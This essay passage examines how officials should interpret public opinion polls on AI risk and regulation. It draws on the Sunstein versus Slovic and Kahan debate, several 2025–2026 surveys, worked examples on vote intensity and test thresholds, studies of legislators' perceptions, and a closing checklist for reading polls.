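Sunstein argued that such fears often rest on mistakes about facts. In one experiment, researchers told people that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein attributed these errors to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Murders come to mind more easily than strokes because they get more news coverage.

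Mistakes like these can lead to deaths. Suppose the government could save five people by spending $100 million on waste sites, or 50 by spending it on radon. If it chose the waste sites because voters feared them, 45 more people would die, and most of those voters would presumably have preferred the radon programme if they had known the figures. Sunstein therefore wanted experts insulated from politics to make such decisions, using cost–benefit analysis. He still wanted them to consider what people care about. In a later reply to critics, which Cultural Cognition Project quotes, he wrote that it is undemocratic to neglect people's values but not to ignore their "errors of fact".

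### Slovic and Kahan's case for public judgement

The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose experiments gave Sunstein much of his evidence, drew a different conclusion from them. He thought ordinary people had a "rival rationality", in which risk is more than a number of deaths. People may object more to a danger a company imposes on them than to one they choose, even if both kill equally often. Sunstein quotes Joe Biden, then a senator, making a version of this argument at a 1994 confirmation hearing. Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactions did but feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost–benefit analysis would change their values.

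*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argues that public fears express ideas about what a good society looks like. Many disputes over risk, including those about guns and nuclear power, divide members of the public from one another as well as from experts. Mental shortcuts alone would not easily explain why people's errors line up so neatly with their values. On this view, when expert cost–benefit analysis corrects the public's mistakes, it also removes popular ideas of the good society from the law.

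Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that culture is one way people come to be mistaken, partly because they pick up beliefs from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing judgements shaped by culture as faulty reasoning. Kahan later cited surveys in which the people most inclined to careful reasoning were also the most divided. That evidence is contested, and it weakens Sunstein's explanation more than his remedy, because people can reason carefully and still reach false beliefs.

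Kahan and colleagues also defended Sunstein's programme on grounds he had not offered. They suggested that cost–benefit analysis may reduce conflict, because officials who talk only about deaths and dollars don't have to declare whose way of life the government prefers. Kahan wrote on the blog Balkinization (2005) that he had come to think economic reasoning quietly does this in many areas of law. This advantage is real, but it depends on people trusting whoever produces the figures.

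Both sides agree that government should respect people's values. The trouble is that an answer to a poll mixes values with beliefs about facts. Suppose a safety rule would cost each household $100 a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000. A household gains from the rule if

reduction in risk × value of avoiding the accident > cost

Ann would pay $50,000 to avoid the accident, so the rule is worth $50 to her and she opposes it. Ben would pay $200,000, so it is worth $200 to him and he supports it. Carla would pay only $50,000, but she wrongly believes the rule cuts the risk by 1 in 250, so she also values it at $200 and supports it. Sunstein would want the government to count Ben's support and correct Carla's mistake. A pollster who asks only whether people support the rule would record the same answer from Ben and Carla.

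Sunstein's remedy also depends on experts who know the answer. Toxicologists can often measure what a chemical does to animals, but nobody has observed how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Even AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction shifted with the wording of the question. When specialists are this uncertain, someone has to decide how cautious to be, and technical skill doesn't give anyone a special right to decide. The case for public influence is therefore stronger on AI than on radon, but it supports letting the public choose the degree of caution, not treating public fear as a measurement of the danger.

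### Seven uses of a poll

Polls are most useful on goals, because people know best what they care about. Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's autumn 2026 survey, roughly eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. About half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and never had to choose between them. Evidence on how much risk people will accept has to come from questions that make them give something up for safety, or from people who have had time to deliberate.

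In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the public would accept tradeoffs for safety, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and to them a slowdown would be a benefit. A harder test would ask whether people would still support the standards if the standards delayed something most people want, such as a medical tool, by two years.

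Polls can also help a government decide whom to put in charge of oversight. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much, so voluntary promises from those leaders are a poor way to give the public confidence in AI safety. But people who distrust companies may not trust a regulator either. Dreksler and colleagues found that trust in governments was often not high. A useful poll would use the same question to measure trust in every candidate for the job, including federal agencies, states and outside auditors. The results would measure only confidence, so the government would still have to examine whether an agency has the staff, money and independence to do the work.

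Surveys are an underrated way of detecting harm. Dreksler and colleagues consider them especially valuable for effects on society that are hard to measure by other means. To detect harm, pollsters should ask people what has happened to them, not what they fear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about AI costing them their job or some of their hours. That figure doesn't show how many have lost either. Asking a probability sample every year about work lost in the past 12 months would come closer. Surveys of experience still can't detect a catastrophe before it happens, and they miss harm that people don't know about, such as when an algorithm rejects their application without their knowledge. They also pick up few cases of rare harms. One that affects one adult in 500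 will turn up in only about two of 1,000 interviews.

An official judging whether people will accept a law needs to know how they react to its terms, including the burdens it would place on them. In Annenberg's survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their own area, including 31% who were strongly opposed, and 21% supported them. These answers are better evidence of local resistance than answers about whether AI is good for the country, because they concern something that might be built nearby. Officials should also find out whether support lasts after people hear opponents' arguments, since support for SB 1047 fell during a single interview.

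Polls are close to useless for estimating the probability of a disaster. Changing the answer format and adding a few examples cut one group's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. To justify using the public's estimates, officials would need evidence that people had answered similar questions accurately before, and no such evidence exists for events that have never happened. Experts' estimates have some of the same weaknesses, so switching to them wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but experts do at least have to give reasons and data that others can examine.

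Technical thresholds are also a matter for specialists, although they can start from a public judgement. Suppose the public, through its representatives, decides that an AI system used in hospitals may make a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 uses. A system that fails exactly that often has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without an error. For that chance to fall to 5%, the number of tests has to be

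n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

If the public wanted at most one error in 10,000 uses, a hospital AI system would need to pass about 30,000 tests. A poll can help policymakers choose between this limit and a looser one, if respondents know the trade-offs of the stricter limit. It can't show how many tests each limit requires, or whether the tests resemble real hospital work.

Choosing between bills is the most demanding use of a poll, because a bill combines goals, overseers, thresholds and predictions about what will work. The best evidence would come from a survey that described the rival bills side by side, including their costs, in words that each bill's sponsors and opponents had agreed on, and that let people say they had no opinion. Even a clear preference would show only which bill people preferred as described. If specialists had good reason to think that the popular bill would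 not prevent the harm it was meant to prevent, a legislator who voted against it could still be respecting what voters wanted.

### Why a majority may not matter at election time

A policy can have broad support but almost no effect on elections if few of its supporters would change their vote over it. In Annenberg's survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. Among 1,000 voters, that is 650 who want more regulation and 80 who want less. If one in 50 of the 650 would change their vote over the issue, and one in four of the 80 would, that is 13 voters who want more regulation and 20 who want less.

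650 × 0.02 = 13 votes

80 × 0.25 = 20 votes

A politician who sided with the majority would then lose more votes than they gained, although eight times as many people agreed with them.

The available figures suggest that AI decides few votes. In the May and June 2026 survey of registered voters that Jain described, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. That figure may understate AI's political importance, since someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot might name jobs or the economy. AI has also gained political attention since then. Fortune reports that AI data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections.

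Many voters also don't yet see AI as an issue that separates the parties. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than in any other area. Democrats and Republicans were still 65 points apart on whether Harris would have done better, though this was the smallest gap of the eight. Most of that gap probably reflects what people think of Trump and Harris.

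When the public pays little attention to AI risk, officials have more freedom, but companies and campaigners who care about the details also have more influence. Public attention can rise suddenly. The EPA inherited laws that Congress had passed one at a time, usually after the damage had become easy to see, and those laws still shaped its work years later. If a visible AI accident led to similar legislation, the rules might fit that accident better than later ones.

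### Do legislators know what voters think?

Polls can influence policy only if politicians see and believe them. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, using New Mexico legislators who met in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. The researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

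The effect may have been larger than the comparison suggested. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment and found signs that legislators had passed the results on to colleagues. If some legislators who weren't sent the results learned about them anyway, the two groups would have voted more alike, and the comparison would understate the poll's effect. Coppock's estimate of the total effect is about twice the original one.

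A later attempt failed almost completely. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% did so in one study and 2.3% in the other, and those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' views. The New Mexico legislators had received figures about a decision they were about to make, while these legislators had to visit a website to find results from a general 2016 survey. Timing and relevance may explain the different outcomes, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

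Legislators have a lot to learn about public opinion. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 state politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. The Niskanen Center describes two other studies. Alexander Furnas found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all thought the public agreed with them more than it did. Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties, and that correcting this mistake didn't change the politicians' own opinions.

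Politicians also influence public opinion. In Broockman and Butler's *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them, and the letters moved those constituents' opinions towards the legislators'. A politician who campaigns for an AI bill and then cites a poll showing that voters back it may partly be citing the effect of their own campaign. A poll taken before the campaign would be better evidence of what voters originally wanted.

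No comparable experiment has used polls on AI, but officials have been surveyed about their own views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials who thought AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
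| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times the margin of error for comparing random samples of that size. Officials' support varied by policy. Stricter data privacy rules were favoured by 80%, and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair by 72%, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial and 58% disagreed.

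Of these officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt well enough informed. Hatz and colleagues didn't ask them what their constituents thought, so the survey can't show how accurately they judge public opinion. If they are like the people Furnas studied, officials who favour regulation will assume that voters do too, and those who oppose it will assume that voters oppose it. On AI, the first group would usually be right that voters favour regulation in general, but either group could be wrong about a particular law.

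### What "too little regulation" leaves open

In Annenberg's survey, 65% said the government was doing "too little" about AI, which is fairly good evidence that Americans want it to do more. The question offered answers on both sides and one in the middle, and the sample was nationally representative. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little", although the Republican majority is within sampling error of half. Quinnipiac's results also suggest that the public wants more government action, so neither poll supports a legislator's claim that people want AI left alone.

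Demand for more regulation extends beyond people who fear AI. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be equally positive and negative, 57% wanted more regulation. Among those who expected a very positive impact, 43% wanted more and 53% thought the current amount was about right. Annenberg presents this last group as the only one in which a majority favored the status quo, but it made up only 7% of the sample, or about 93 people. In a group that size, the margin of error for the gap between two answers is about 20 points, so the 10-point gap may be due to chance.

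Respondents who answer "too little" are comparing the amount of regulation they want with the amount they think exists. Someone who believes there are no rules may answer "too little" even though existing laws would satisfy them. Respondents may also have had different problems in mind, such as privacy, jobs, electricity bills or loss of control. Quinnipiac's finding that 91% consider "guardrails" important is even vaguer, as is the near-universal agreement that AI requires careful management.

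A member of Congress has to choose between specific policies. One AI bill might require a company to get government approval before it releases a powerful model. Another might let the company release the model after an outside audit, and a third might only make it pay for harm afterwards. All three would increase regulation, so someone in the 65% could support all of them, or support one and oppose the others. The Annenberg and Quinnipiac questions don't mention any bill, so their results can't show which one voters would choose.

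Quinnipiac's 86% is some reason to prefer bills with independent standards over bills that rely on companies' own promises. It doesn't settle who would write the standards, which models they would cover, or whether a company that failed to meet them would pay a fine or have to withdraw its product. SB 1047's supporters and opponents fought over these details, and support for that bill depended heavily on how pollsters described them.

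Another Quinnipiac question shows how support for a strict policy can shrink when people have alternatives. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, almost two-thirds backed an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Different samples, dates and wording may explain part of the difference. But many people who would accept a halt probably prefer a slowdown, which matters to a legislator who could vote for either.

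Poll results are especially easy to misuse in defending bills that would override state laws. In Annenberg's survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation instead of the states, which a supporter of a national law could quote as approval for cancelling state rules. But a government can lead without stopping others from acting, and in the 2025 poll for Common Sense Media, 59% opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the budget bill. The 52% figure would be relevant to a choice between a federal and a state regulator with the same powers, but it is little evidence of support for replacing a strict state law with a weaker federal one.

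### A checklist for an official handed a poll

1. Get the full questionnaire, including everything respondents read or answered before the question. If the sponsor won't release it, don't use the result.
2. Find out who paid for the poll, how they recruited the sample, and how many people are in any subgroup they mention.
3. Compare the question with the decision you have to make. If it describes a different policy, or only a general wish for "regulation" or "guardrails", it can't tell you how to vote on a bill.
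4. Look for a cost that respondents would mind paying and an argument that the other side would recognise as its own.
5. Check how many people had no opinion, and whether the questionnaire let them say so.
6. Look for another poll that used different wording. Rely on the direction both polls support, and not on the larger percentage.
7. Separate what people want from what they believe. Take the first seriously as evidence about goals, and check the second with someone who can test it.
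8. Ask how many people would change their vote over the issue. Use the answer to judge the politics, and not to judge whether the policy is right.
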